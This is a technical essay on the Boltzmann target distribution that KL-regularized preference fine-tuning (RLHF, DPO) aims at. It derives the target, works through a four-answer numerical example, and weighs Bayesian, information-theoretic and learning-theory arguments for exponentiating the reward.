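# The Boltzmann target in preference fine-tuning and its alternatives

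## The distribution that preference fine-tuning aims at

In preference fine-tuning, people compare a language model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the answers people prefer. This stage follows pre-training, where the model learns to predict text, and usually supervised fine-tuning on good example answers. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a scoring function to the comparisons, then train the model to give answers that score well without differing too much from those of the starting model.

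That second training problem has an exact solution, which we can write down without training anything. It is a probability distribution over answers in which each answer's probability is the starting model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the answer's score, rescaled so that the total is one. Physicists call this a Boltzmann distribution. It determines how often a perfectly trained model would give the best answer, a merely good one, a rare one or a bad one. Researchers disagree about whether these proportions are right, and some have proposed other target distributions.

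### Answers, comparisons and rewards

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. It assigns probabilities one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and their product is π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, π is called a policy. The policy before preference fine-tuning is the reference policy, π_ref.

Human judgement enters preference fine-tuning through labellers' choices between responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an OpenAI paper whose procedure later work adopted, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labellers four continuations of a text and asked them to choose the best. They had tried asking for absolute scores, but people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained numbers. In later work, labellers usually see two responses and choose the better one.

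To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and people prefer y1 to y2 with probability

σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, the predicted choices split evenly between them. A reward gap of 1 gives a split of 73% to 27%, and a gap of 2 gives 88% to 12%. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and developers train the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Only differences in reward matter, because, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted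 choices nor the solution of the training problem.

Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, A, B, C and D. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 2. The reference policy therefore gives the worst answer most often and the best answer least often. With these rewards, people would choose B over A 73% of the time and would split evenly between B and C.

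### Reward minus distance

The obvious training objective is the average reward of the model's answers. A model that maximizes it always answers D, because any probability on a lower-scoring answer reduces the average. If several answers tie for the highest reward, the model can divide its probability among them. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the optimum is this extreme even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

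RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The divergence of π from π_ref is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. A policy that always answers D has a divergence of log(1/0.05), about 3.0, from the reference. The order of the two policies matters. If they are swapped, the divergence is infinite, because the reference sometimes gives answers to which the always-D policy assigns probability zero.

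The full objective for one prompt is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

with the expectation over answers drawn from π. The number β is a price: how much reward a policy must gain to justify one unit of divergence. In the example, leaving the model alone scores 0.45 at any β (the reference's average reward, with no penalty). Always answering D scores 2 − 3.0β. At β = 1 that is about −1.0, much worse than doing nothing, and at β = 0.25 it is 1.25, much better.

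Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It encourages varied output and keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. In their style experiments, it also defined part of the task, since they asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### The exact solution

The objective has a tidy rearrangement, and Rafailov and colleagues give it in full. Start by writing it as one sum:

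J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x,y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The reward r is the same thing as β · log(exp(r/β)), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) ] )

This is nearly a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets. The trouble is that the bracketed numbers do not add up to one, so they do not form a distribution. Let Z(x) be their sum, which has the name partition function, and divide by it:

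π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Now the bracket equals Z(x) · π*(y|x). Since Z(x) is the same for every answer, its logarithm comes out of the sum:

J(π) = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β · log Z(x)

The second term does not contain π, so training cannot affect it. The first term is zero when π equals π* and negative for every other policy, so π* is the unique optimum and the highest attainable score is β · log Z(x). The KL divergence in the last line measures distance from the target, unlike the KL penalty, which measures distance from the starting model.

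Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result without calculus, from the single fact that a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. He requires that Z be finite, which holds whenever the number of answers is finite or the reward has an upper bound. With many prompts, the objective is an average over them, so *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) solves the problem separately for each prompt.

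*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that if π gives any probability to an answer that π_ref never produces, the divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. Therefore, no finite reward can bring such an answer into the target.

This mathematics applies beyond language models. Dymetman traces the exponential form to statistical physics, to work on control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and to Ziebart's work on reinforcement learning (2010). He says people fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. The distribution is therefore variously called a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, a softmax policy, or an exponential tilt.

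### The four answers at two temperatures

The target probabilities in the example come from multiplying each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The factor is exp(r) at β = 1 and exp(4r) at β = 0.25.

| Answer | π_ref | Reward | π_ref · exp(r) | Target at β = 1 | π_ref · exp(4r) | Target at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 × 1 = 0.600 | 0.312 | 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 | 0.004 |
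| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 × 2.718 = 0.680 | 0.354 | 0.25 × 54.60 = 13.65 | 0.081 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 × 2.718 = 0.272 | 0.142 | 0.10 × 54.60 = 5.46 | 0.032 |
| D | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 × 7.389 = 0.369 | 0.192 | 0.05 × 2,981 = 149.05 | 0.883 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 1.921 | 1 | Z = 168.76 | 1 |

At β = 1, the target is a compromise between the rewards and the starting model. The probability of D almost quadruples, from 0.05 to 0.19, but the worst answer still comes up nearly a third of the time. At β = 0.25, the same rewards and starting model give a policy that answers D 88% of the time.

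We can check the identity from the derivation with this example. At β = 1 the best possible score is log 1.921, or 0.653. Always answering D scores −0.996, a shortfall of 1.649. This shortfall equals the KL divergence of the always-D policy from the target, log(1/0.192).

The two limits follow from the factor exp(r/β). When β is very large, r/β is close to zero and the factor is close to one for every answer, so the target is close to the reference policy. As β shrinks towards zero, the factor for the highest-reward answer becomes far larger than the others, and the target approaches "always D". If two answers tied for the highest reward, they would share the probability in the ratio the reference policy gives them. β is called the temperature because a physical system similarly spreads over many states when hot and settles into the lowest-energy state when cold.

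A value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, because doubling both leaves r/β, and therefore the target, unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's outputs. Rewards taken directly from the Bradley–Terry model already have a fixed scale, on which a gap of 1 always corresponds to a 73% preference. On that scale, the default of β = 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues use is a low temperature, and it would give D more than 99.9% of the probability in the example.

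### Choosing a target and reaching it

So far nobody has trained anything. Korbak and colleagues make a good deal of this. Fine-tuning, in their description, consists of two decisions that the usual talk of "maximising reward" runs together. One is which distribution the model ought to follow, and they call this modelling. The other is how to get a model, or at least its outputs, to follow it, and they call this inference. The words come from Bayesian statistics, where π_ref plays the part of the prior belief, exp(r/β) the evidence and π* the updated belief. (Whether that reading gives a reason to exponentiate the reward is a separate question.)

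The exponential is one modelling choice, and Korbak and colleagues mention another for yes-or-no requirements, such as never using a curse word. This rule sets the probability of every unacceptable response to zero and rescales the reference probabilities of the rest to sum to one. If A were the only unacceptable answer in the example, B, C and D would have probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, in the same proportions as before.

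Three main inference methods target the same π*. The original is reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It samples responses from the current policy, scores each with r − β · log(π/π_ref), and updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It turns the formula for the target around to give the reward:

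r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term β · log Z(x), which nobody can compute for a real language model, cancels. The resulting formula expresses people's choices in terms of the policy, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparison data. With the β = 1 target above, the log-ratio is log(0.354/0.25) = 0.35 for B and log(0.312/0.60) = −0.65 for A. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, which matches the 73% preference.

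The remaining method leaves the model unchanged. It draws answers from the reference policy and keeps each with probability exp((r − 2)/β), where 2 is the top reward in the example. The kept answers follow π* exactly. About 26% of draws are kept at β = 1 but only 6% at β = 0.25, so each kept answer takes more draws as the target moves away from the starting model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies sampling of this general kind to agents whose internals the developer cannot retrain.

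The separation matters because a team can choose the wrong target distribution or fail to reach the right one. Rafailov and colleagues found some evidence of the second failure. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the known true reward, and compared 22 runs of several methods by the reward reached at each distance from the reference model. DPO and PPO share the same objective, but DPO got more reward at every distance, even against a version of PPO with direct access to the true reward. This experiment used one small model on one easy task, so it is weak evidence about which algorithm is better today, but it shows that two methods with the same target can produce different distributions.

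Other observations also suggest that training may not reach its target. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different KL distances, which could not happen if they had all used the same reward model and reached the target. For some experiments, they instead adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 paper on the risks of models trained to predict, argues that explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues add that a language model's parameters may be unable to represent π*, and that their account does not explain why average reward grows roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training.

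The formula for π* thus describes the optimum of the objective and only approximates any trained model. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) build a theory of reward hacking in which post-training produces the exponential tilt, and they call this a simplifying assumption. The assumption is reasonable for comparing targets, because if a target has the wrong proportions, a better optimiser will only reproduce them more faithfully.

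### What an alternative can change

It is tempting to think of the Boltzmann target as one shape among many, so that a critic could simply pick another. The mathematics makes this less simple. Take any distribution π' that gives positive probability to exactly the answers that π_ref does, and define a reward by

r'(x,y) = β · log( π'(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

A policy π' is the Boltzmann target of the reward r' = β log(π'/π_ref), because multiplying π_ref by exp(r'/β) gives π', with Z equal to 1. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* when they treat a policy's own log-ratios as scores and use them to rank computer programs by the tests they pass. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, with β and π_ref fixed and π_ref positive everywhere, every reward function differs from exactly one reward of this form by only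 a constant for each prompt. Policies and rewards therefore correspond one to one if rewards that differ only by such constants are treated as the same.

The exponential form alone therefore excludes very few targets. It rules out targets that assign zero probability to an answer the reference model sometimes gives, as the curse-word filter does. Even these are limits of Boltzmann targets as the reward for the unwanted answers goes to negative infinity.

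Preference fine-tuning rules out some target distributions because it uses one particular reward in the formula, the one fitted to people's comparisons. Suppose the target for the example's policy were 10% for A and 30% each for B, C and D. At β = 1, the formula above requires rewards of −1.79, 0.18, 1.10 and 1.79, so C needs 0.92 more reward than B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap would mean people choose C over B 71% of the time, but in fact they split evenly. C needs the extra reward only because the reference policy produces B two and a half times as often. A reward model that fits the comparisons correctly gives B and C equal rewards, so it will never produce this gap.

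Once the reward is fitted, only β can be adjusted, and changing it moves the target along a single curve from the reference policy to "always D". B and C never have equal shares on that curve. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that the target can't raise or lower any answer's probability by more than a fixed factor, which is exp(1/β) when rewards span one unit. Rewards in the example span two units, so at β = 1 no answer's probability can grow or shrink by more than a factor of e², about 7.4, even if people want a larger change.

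A developer also can't build a target into the reward and then adjust β freely. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on learning from verbal feedback, works through a case where the reward is the log-ratio between a desired distribution and the reference. At β = 1 the solution is the desired distribution, but at smaller β it exaggerates every difference between the desired distribution and the reference. With the rewards just computed for the 10/30/30/30 target, β = 0.5 gives shares of about 1%, 12%, 29% and 59%. The same β also normally applies to every prompt, whether it has one correct answer or many good ones.

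A proposal for a different target can thus change the reward before exponentiating it, let β vary, replace the KL penalty, or take the desired proportions from data about people instead of using a reward. If the resulting target has the same support as the reference policy, it can always be written as a Boltzmann target for some reward. The important parts of the proposal are how that reward differs from the one the comparisons give evidence for, and what justifies the difference.

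## Why the reward is exponentiated

Engineers chose KL divergence as a penalty to keep a model's output fluent and varied, and the exponentiated reward was an unplanned mathematical consequence of that choice. Better arguments for it came later, from Bayesian statistics, from the limits of what comparisons can reveal about a reward, and from learning theory. In a few of these arguments, the exponential follows necessarily from premises that a developer may or may not accept. The others support it only as an attractive or permissible choice.

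### The penalty came first

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) made early use of the penalty in *Sequence Tutor*, a paper on generating music. They began with a neural network that had learned to predict the next note of a melody. Such networks produce tunes that wander and repeat notes too often, so the researchers rewarded theirs for following rules of music theory. They did not trust the rules to define a good tune, and they expected training on the reward alone to overwrite what the network had learned from real melodies.

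Jaques and colleagues' simplest remedy was to add the logarithm of the original network's probability to the reward. With weight β on that term, an answer's score is r + β · log π_ref. This favours answers the original network was likely to give, but the policy that maximizes the score is still deterministic. In the four-answer example at β = 1, A, B, C and D score −0.51, −0.39, −1.30 and −1.00, so the best policy always answers B. Jaques and colleagues had to add randomness after training, by sampling each note with probability proportional to the exponential of its learned value.

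Their other remedy came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pays for departing from a prior policy. The KL penalty contains the same log-probability term and one more:

−β · KL(π‖π_ref) = β · E[log π_ref(y|x)] + β · H(π), where H(π) = −Σ_y π(y|x) · log π(y|x).

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. With this term, the optimal policy is no longer deterministic. Jaques and colleagues describe the entropy term as a by-product of minimizing the KL divergence, which they welcomed because they wanted varied melodies.

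The exponential also comes from the entropy term. At the optimum, moving a small amount of probability from one answer to another cannot raise the objective, so r − β · log(π/π_ref) must be the same for every answer. In the β = 1 target, this quantity is 0 − log(0.312/0.60) for A, 1 − log(0.354/0.25) for B, and 2 − log(0.192/0.05) for D, all of which equal 0.653. Solving for π inverts the logarithm, which gives an exponential. A penalty built from a different function would produce a different curve.

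Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to conversation. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, they trained chatbots on a fixed record of people talking to more than 40 earlier dialogue models. The rewards were signs of a good conversation, such as positive sentiment and longer chats. The bots chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000, and the record covered few of the possible replies, so many estimates of a reply's value were mostly noise. An algorithm that picks the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high by chance.

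The penalty's log-probability term steered the bot towards realistic replies, which the record was more likely to cover. Its entropy term countered the known tendency of dialogue models to fall back on a handful of dull replies. Jaques and colleagues also argued that the exponential form helped, because it replaces the maximum over noisy estimates with a smooth average that overestimates less. Soft rules do have this advantage over hard ones, but it is not a reason to choose the exponential over other soft rules.

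Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from these two papers. They used the exponential formula only as a benchmark for their trained policies. In one experiment the reward was a known sentiment classifier, so they could estimate the best attainable score by drawing many continuations from the original model and weighting each by exp(r/β). After two million training samples their policies fell well short of that estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap. They gave no reason for wanting a policy to produce continuations in these proportions.

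The exponential follows from the choice of penalty. The penalty was introduced to keep the text fluent and varied, and because the reward is reliable only on familiar text, but these reasons would also have justified many other penalties.

### The smallest change that buys a given reward

The same distribution had appeared in information theory decades earlier. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, trace it to Kullback and Khairat (1966) and to Csiszar's *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (1975). Csiszar studied how to project a starting distribution onto a convex set of permitted ones, which means finding the permitted distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting one.

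In fine-tuning, the permitted set is every policy whose average reward reaches some required level. The permitted policy closest to the reference is an exponential tilt of the reference, with β set so that the average reward meets that level. The β = 1 target in the example has an average reward of 0.88 and a divergence of 0.227 from the reference. Moving 0.215 of probability from A to D would give the same average reward but a larger divergence, 0.271.

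This argument is better than the historical one because it explains what the exponential weighting achieves. If a developer wants a certain average reward with the least possible change to the model, exponential tilting is the only solution, provided that KL divergence is the right measure of change and the average is the right summary of reward. A developer concerned about the worst answers rather than the average would permit a different set of models.

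A related principle uses entropy instead of distance from a starting model. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues studied how to infer a reward from observed behaviour. Many distributions over behaviour can fit the same observations, and the maximum-entropy principle selects the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond them. That distribution is also exponential in the reward. Jaques and colleagues point out that this amounts to KL control with a flat prior. A language model's prior is far from flat, since almost all strings of words are gibberish, so maximum entropy alone would be a poor guide for fine-tuning without a reference policy to keep the text fluent.

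### A posterior, if the reward is a likelihood

The exponential looks less like an accident in the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues, with the reference policy as the prior. The evidence is a yes-or-no event O, where O = 1 means that the answer meets the standard the reward represents. The likelihood of that event is defined as

p(O=1|y) = exp(r(y)/β).

A probability can't exceed one, so the rewards must first be shifted until none is above zero. Bayes' theorem then gives

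p(y|O=1) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / p(O=1),

which is the Boltzmann target. In the example, subtracting 2 from every reward gives likelihoods of 0.135, 0.368, 0.368 and 1 at β = 1. Weighted by the prior, they sum to 0.26, the overall probability that an answer meets the standard. Dividing by 0.26 gives 0.312, 0.354, 0.142 and 0.192 once more.

The training objective has a meaning in this picture as well. For any policy π,

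log p(O=1) ≥ E[r(y)/β] − KL(π‖π_ref),

with the expectation over answers drawn from π, and the two sides are equal only when π is the posterior. The right-hand side is the RLHF objective divided by β. Statisticians call it the evidence lower bound, and raising it until it touches the left-hand side is a standard way to approximate a posterior, known as variational inference. The KL penalty then needs no separate excuse, because it belongs to the bound.

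All of this follows from taking exp(r/β) as the likelihood, which Bayes' theorem does not require. That likelihood has to be assumed except when r is defined as the logarithm of a probability, such as the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then exp(r) is that probability, and the target at β = 1 is exactly the original model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive.

A reward fitted to comparisons instead measures how often one answer beats another. The most direct Bayesian use of it would be to condition on the answer winning a comparison. If the evidence is a win against A, the Bradley–Terry likelihoods are 0.5 for A, 0.73 for B and C, and 0.88 for D, and the posterior gives D 7%. If the evidence is a win against D, the posterior gives D 13%. The Boltzmann target at β = 1 gives D 19%, which the posterior approaches as the opponent becomes arbitrarily strong. These are all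 legitimate posteriors from the same prior and reward, and Bayesian reasoning doesn't determine which to use until someone specifies what the model is supposed to condition on.

The temperature β raises a similar difficulty. Setting β = 0.25 raises each likelihood to the fourth power, as though four independent judges had all approved the answer, and β = 0.1 corresponds to ten judges. Usually these judges don't exist, and a developer picks β because the resulting model behaves well. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective so far gives little guidance on such settings.

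### How people choose and how a model should answer

The Bradley–Terry model also contains an exponential, but that one describes how labellers choose between responses. Accepting it doesn't commit anyone to the exponential in the Boltzmann target, which prescribes a policy.

The exponential in the model of labellers' choices has a separate origin in Luce's axiom of choice, from mathematical psychology. The axiom implies that each option has a positive value and that people choose it with probability equal to its share of the total value. Writing each value as exp(r) turns the shares into a softmax. Stanford's *Reward Models* lecture slides describe the version common in robotics, called Boltzmann rationality, in which a person chooses a course of behaviour with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. A perfectly rational person would always choose the best option, but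 the softmax allows for errors, with small ones more common than large ones.

With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model. With four it is the model that Ziegler and colleagues fitted when labellers picked the best of four continuations. Labellers who saw all four answers in the example would choose A 7% of the time, B and C 20% each, and D 53%. The policy target at β = 1 gives D only 19%. The labellers see every answer side by side, whereas the policy inherits the reference model's habit of producing A. (The two distributions coincide when β is 1 and the reference policy gives every answer the same probability.)

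Critics have found a defect in Boltzmann rationality that the policy target does not share. Bobu and colleagues, whose paper on the LESS model the Stanford slides summarize, observed that the softmax does not account for similarity between options. If a paraphrase of D with the same reward is added to the four answers, the predicted chance that labellers will pick D or its paraphrase is 70%, up from 53% for D alone, although labellers have no new reason to like what D says. LESS ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections") corrects this by discounting options that resemble others in the set.

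The policy target avoids this problem because it weights each response by its reference probability. If the model sometimes words D one way and sometimes the other, the two wordings share D's original 5%. Both are multiplied by the same factor, so together they still get 19%. This flaw in the model of human choice is therefore not a direct objection to the target.

A wrong choice model can still do harm indirectly, through the reward. The Stanford slides report simulations in which a learner tried to infer a person's reward from biased behaviour. The inference was very poor when the learner treated the biases as Boltzmann noise, but when it modelled them correctly, biased behaviour was even more informative than rational behaviour. Exponentiation then magnifies any error the choice model has introduced. If people prefer an answer to its rival 99.9% of the time, Bradley–Terry puts it 6.9 units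 of reward ahead. A model with normally distributed noise, scaled so that a gap of 1 still means a 73% preference, puts it only 5.0 units ahead. At β = 1, the first gap multiplies the answer's odds over its rival by about 1,000, and the second by about 150. Comparison data can rarely show which model is right at such extremes, because almost every labeller makes the same choice.

### Constants and sums

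Comparisons determine the reward only up to an added constant, so any sensible target should not depend on that constant. The Boltzmann target meets this requirement because adding a constant to the reward multiplies every weight by the same factor, which normalization removes. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) relies on this property.

Other weighting rules can fail this test. If the developer multiplied each reference probability by 1 + r instead of exp(r), D would get 10% in the example. But if the reward model gave rewards of 10, 11, 11 and 12 instead of 0, 1, 1 and 2, D would get 6%, even though both sets of rewards predict the same choices.

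Among targets of the form π_ref · g(r)/Z, where g is positive and continuous, only those with an exponential g stay the same when a constant c is added to every reward. This requires the ratio g(r1 + c)/g(r2 + c) to equal g(r1)/g(r2) for every c. Only functions proportional to exp(kr) satisfy this, and k corresponds to 1/β.

However, the family includes only rules that set an answer's weight from that answer's own reward, regardless of the other answers' rewards. For each prompt, Kang subtracts the reference policy's average reward from every reward, as a harmless convention. If a developer did this first, they could then apply any g, and adding a constant to all the rewards would not change the result. Adding a constant also has no effect on the rule "always give the best answer", or on the optimum of any objective of the form average reward minus a penalty on the policy, because adding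 c to the rewards adds c to every policy's score.

With the exponential, the odds between two answers depend only on those two answers. The odds of B against A are their reference odds times exp((r_B − r_A)/β), regardless of what other answers the model could give. Luce's axiom assumes the same independence in people's choices. This independence makes the target easy to reason about, but a developer who cares about variety could reasonably want an answer's probability to depend on whether a near-copy of it is already likely.

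A second property of the exponential is that a reward made of parts can be applied one part at a time. Suppose an answer's reward is the sum of a score for accuracy and a score for clarity. Since exp(a + b) = exp(a) · exp(b), tilting the model by accuracy and then tilting the result by clarity gives the same policy as tilting once by the sum. The order does not matter, as long as β stays the same and the second stage uses the first stage's result as its reference. The rule 1 + r lacks this property. If D earns 1 for accuracy and 1 for clarity, two stages multiply its weight by (1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 4, while a single stage multiplies it by 1 + 2 = 3.

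Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016) derived the exponential rule for updating beliefs with a loss function when there is no likelihood. They required that updating on two losses in succession give the same result as updating once on their sum. The same algebra applies to fine-tuning, with reward in place of loss. Among rules that multiply a prior by some function of the score, this requirement forces the function to be exponential but does not determine β.

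The assumption that scores should add can be wrong. Wang and colleagues show what this assumption implies by writing the target as a product of distributions, one for the reference model and one for each reward model, each raised to a power. Multiplying the distributions treats each as independent evidence. In a simplified model with two possible answers, suppose each reward model's evidence for the correct answer has a mean and standard deviation of 1. With four independent reward models, the answer with the higher combined score is correct 98% of the time. If the correlation between them is 0.5, this falls to 90%, and adding more models cannot raise it above about 92%.

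Each correlated score added to the reward makes the target more concentrated, as if the score were new evidence. For example, using the same reward model twice in succession has the same effect as halving β. A coherent rule for combining rewards is useful, but it treats a second reward the same way whether that reward adds information or repeats the first.

### An inverse in which Z cancels

The exponential is popular today largely because it is convenient. DPO works because taking the logarithm of the target formula turns the unknown constant Z from a factor into an added term, which cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another.

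If the reference policy were reweighted by 1 + r instead of by an exponential of the reward, the reward would be r = Z · π/π_ref − 1. The difference between two rewards would still have Z as a factor, and computing Z requires summing over every possible response.

The cancellation is a practical reason to choose the exponential. It affects only how a developer reaches the target, so it doesn't show whether the target's proportions are good. Many other penalties also leave an unknown constant that cancels when one reward is subtracted from another.

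The target can also be sampled approximately without training the model, by drawing n answers from the reference model and picking one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Wang and colleagues cite a proof that the KL divergence between the target and the resulting distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But the procedure only reweights samples, so it would work just as easily with any other positive weighting.

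### What few samples can teach

The newest arguments concern how much data a learner needs. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, study a learner who must discover the reward by acting. In each of T rounds, the learner chooses a distribution over actions, draws an action from it, and observes a noisy reward. The aim is to match the Boltzmann target of the true reward. The loss in each round is β · KL(π‖π*), which equals the gap between the policy's score and the best attainable score.

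In the classical version of the problem, which is to find the single best action, total regret grows roughly with the square root of T, the number of rounds. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh prove that for the Boltzmann target it grows only with the logarithm of T in standard settings, as others had already shown in particular cases. When T is one million, its square root is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is about 14.

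Exponentiating the reward limits the loss from small errors in estimating it. A learner that must pick the single best action and misjudges a reward by ε can end up with an action ε worse than the best. The Boltzmann target changes smoothly with the reward, and the objective is nearly flat around its maximum, so a small error lowers the objective very little. In the four-answer example at β = 1, overestimating D's reward by 0.2 lowers the objective by 0.0034, and halving the error to 0.1 reduces that loss by a factor of about four, to 0.0008.

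The theorems assume that rewards lie in a known range, that the true reward belongs to a class of functions the learner is considering, and that the learner observes rewards directly, which labellers' comparisons do not provide. They also hold the temperature β fixed. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh give their guarantee over T rounds as roughly the smaller of √(T · log T) and (1/β) · log T, ignoring constants. The logarithmic term becomes the smaller one after about 650 rounds at β = 0.1, but only after about 117,000 at β = 0.01. As β shrinks, the target approaches always choosing the best action, and the advantage of the logarithmic term disappears.

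Kang studies the same kind of training but asks how fast it identifies the top answer, since many applications use a reward model only to pick that answer. Under existing guarantees, making the shortfall in the full Boltzmann objective 100 times smaller takes about 100 times as many comparisons. Reducing the shortfall from picking the wrong top answer by the same factor takes only a fixed number of extra comparisons. When training collects its comparisons as it goes, the total expected loss from wrong top answers stays bounded however long it runs.

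This result assumes that the best answer to every prompt beats all the others by some minimum margin, under both the true reward and every other reward function the learner considers. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but a request for a poem has many answers that tie or nearly tie. How the target divides probability among answers matters most for prompts like these.

Together, the two papers show that a smooth target is easy to learn and that the top answer can be even easier. Neither compares the exponential with other smooth targets. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh also measure error as distance from the Boltzmann distribution, so their theorems can't justify choosing that distribution.

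### Whether the answers should vary at all

Every argument so far assumes that a fine-tuned model should keep some randomness. Korbak and colleagues defend this assumption. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and one text were the best, they would not want a model that produced only that text. They concede that in translation or summarization one may care only about the single best output, but they give two reasons to want the whole distribution even then. First, the distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and in large models such estimates tend to be well calibrated. Second, the most probable output is often poor, so methods that draw many outputs and look for agreement among them do better.

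Both reasons concern how to find a good answer when it is uncertain which answers are good. They don't justify sometimes giving another answer when the best one is already known. On a single question with a perfect reward, choosing at random can't give a higher expected reward than always choosing the best answer.

If a user wants ten different drafts, the reward can score the set of drafts together, or score each new attempt on the assumption that the earlier ones failed. Staying close to the reference model is a clumsy way to get variety. In the example, two independent draws from the β = 1 target are identical 28% of the time, and at least one of them is A, the worst answer, 53% of the time. A reward for variety could instead favor a set containing B, C and D.

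On this view, the KL penalty is a training tool that keeps the model sampling varied answers and slows its drift away from the text on which the reward model is accurate. Other tools can do this too. PPO already limits how far each update may move the policy, and with careful tuning it can work without a KL term in the reward. As long as fine-tuning changes the model only slightly, any reasonable method of increasing reward while limiting change should give similar results. The exponential would then describe the distribution that training approaches in theory, but would give little reason to aim for that distribution.

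The first of two serious replies assumes that a language model is meant to predict text accurately, and that developers steer it by asking what it would predict under some condition. Fine-tuning should then produce a conditional distribution of the original model, and pushing further towards the highest reward would make its predictions less accurate. This justifies the exponential only when exp(r/β) is the actual probability of the condition, which it isn't when the reward is fitted to labellers' preferences and β is chosen by trial and error.

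The other reply is that no reward is perfect. Human text already contains much knowledge and a rough approximation of human values, so a reward model that only has to correct it has an easier task than one that must specify good behaviour from nothing. Anyone who distrusts the reward should therefore give some weight to the reference model, and may always have to if people never learn to judge complex answers reliably. I find no weakness in this as a case for staying near the reference model, but it doesn't establish what form the compromise between the two should take.

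Korbak and colleagues also appeal to experience, observing that maximizing reward without a KL term degrades a model's output, while methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Their main example of such a method, generative distributional control, minimizes the forward KL divergence to a target that is itself an exponential tilt. The comparison therefore supports aiming at some distribution near the reference model, but it does not test whether a target with different proportions would have done as well.

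## How reward gaps and the reference model set the probabilities

In logarithms, the Boltzmann target's odds between two answers are the sum of two terms:

log( π*(y1) / π*(y2) ) = log( π_ref(y1) / π_ref(y2) ) + ( r(y1) − r(y2) ) / β.

The first term on the right depends on how often the reference model gives each answer, and the second on the gap between their rewards. For D and A in the four-answer example at β = 1, the terms are −2.48 and 2. They sum to −0.48, so the target gives D about 0.62 times as often as A, which matches the probabilities computed earlier, 0.192 for D and 0.312 for A.

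Fine-tuned language models often give less varied answers than the models they started from, as Kirk and colleagues had reported by 2023. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used the log-ratio to argue that, under common settings, the target itself has little variety, so even a perfectly trained model would show little.

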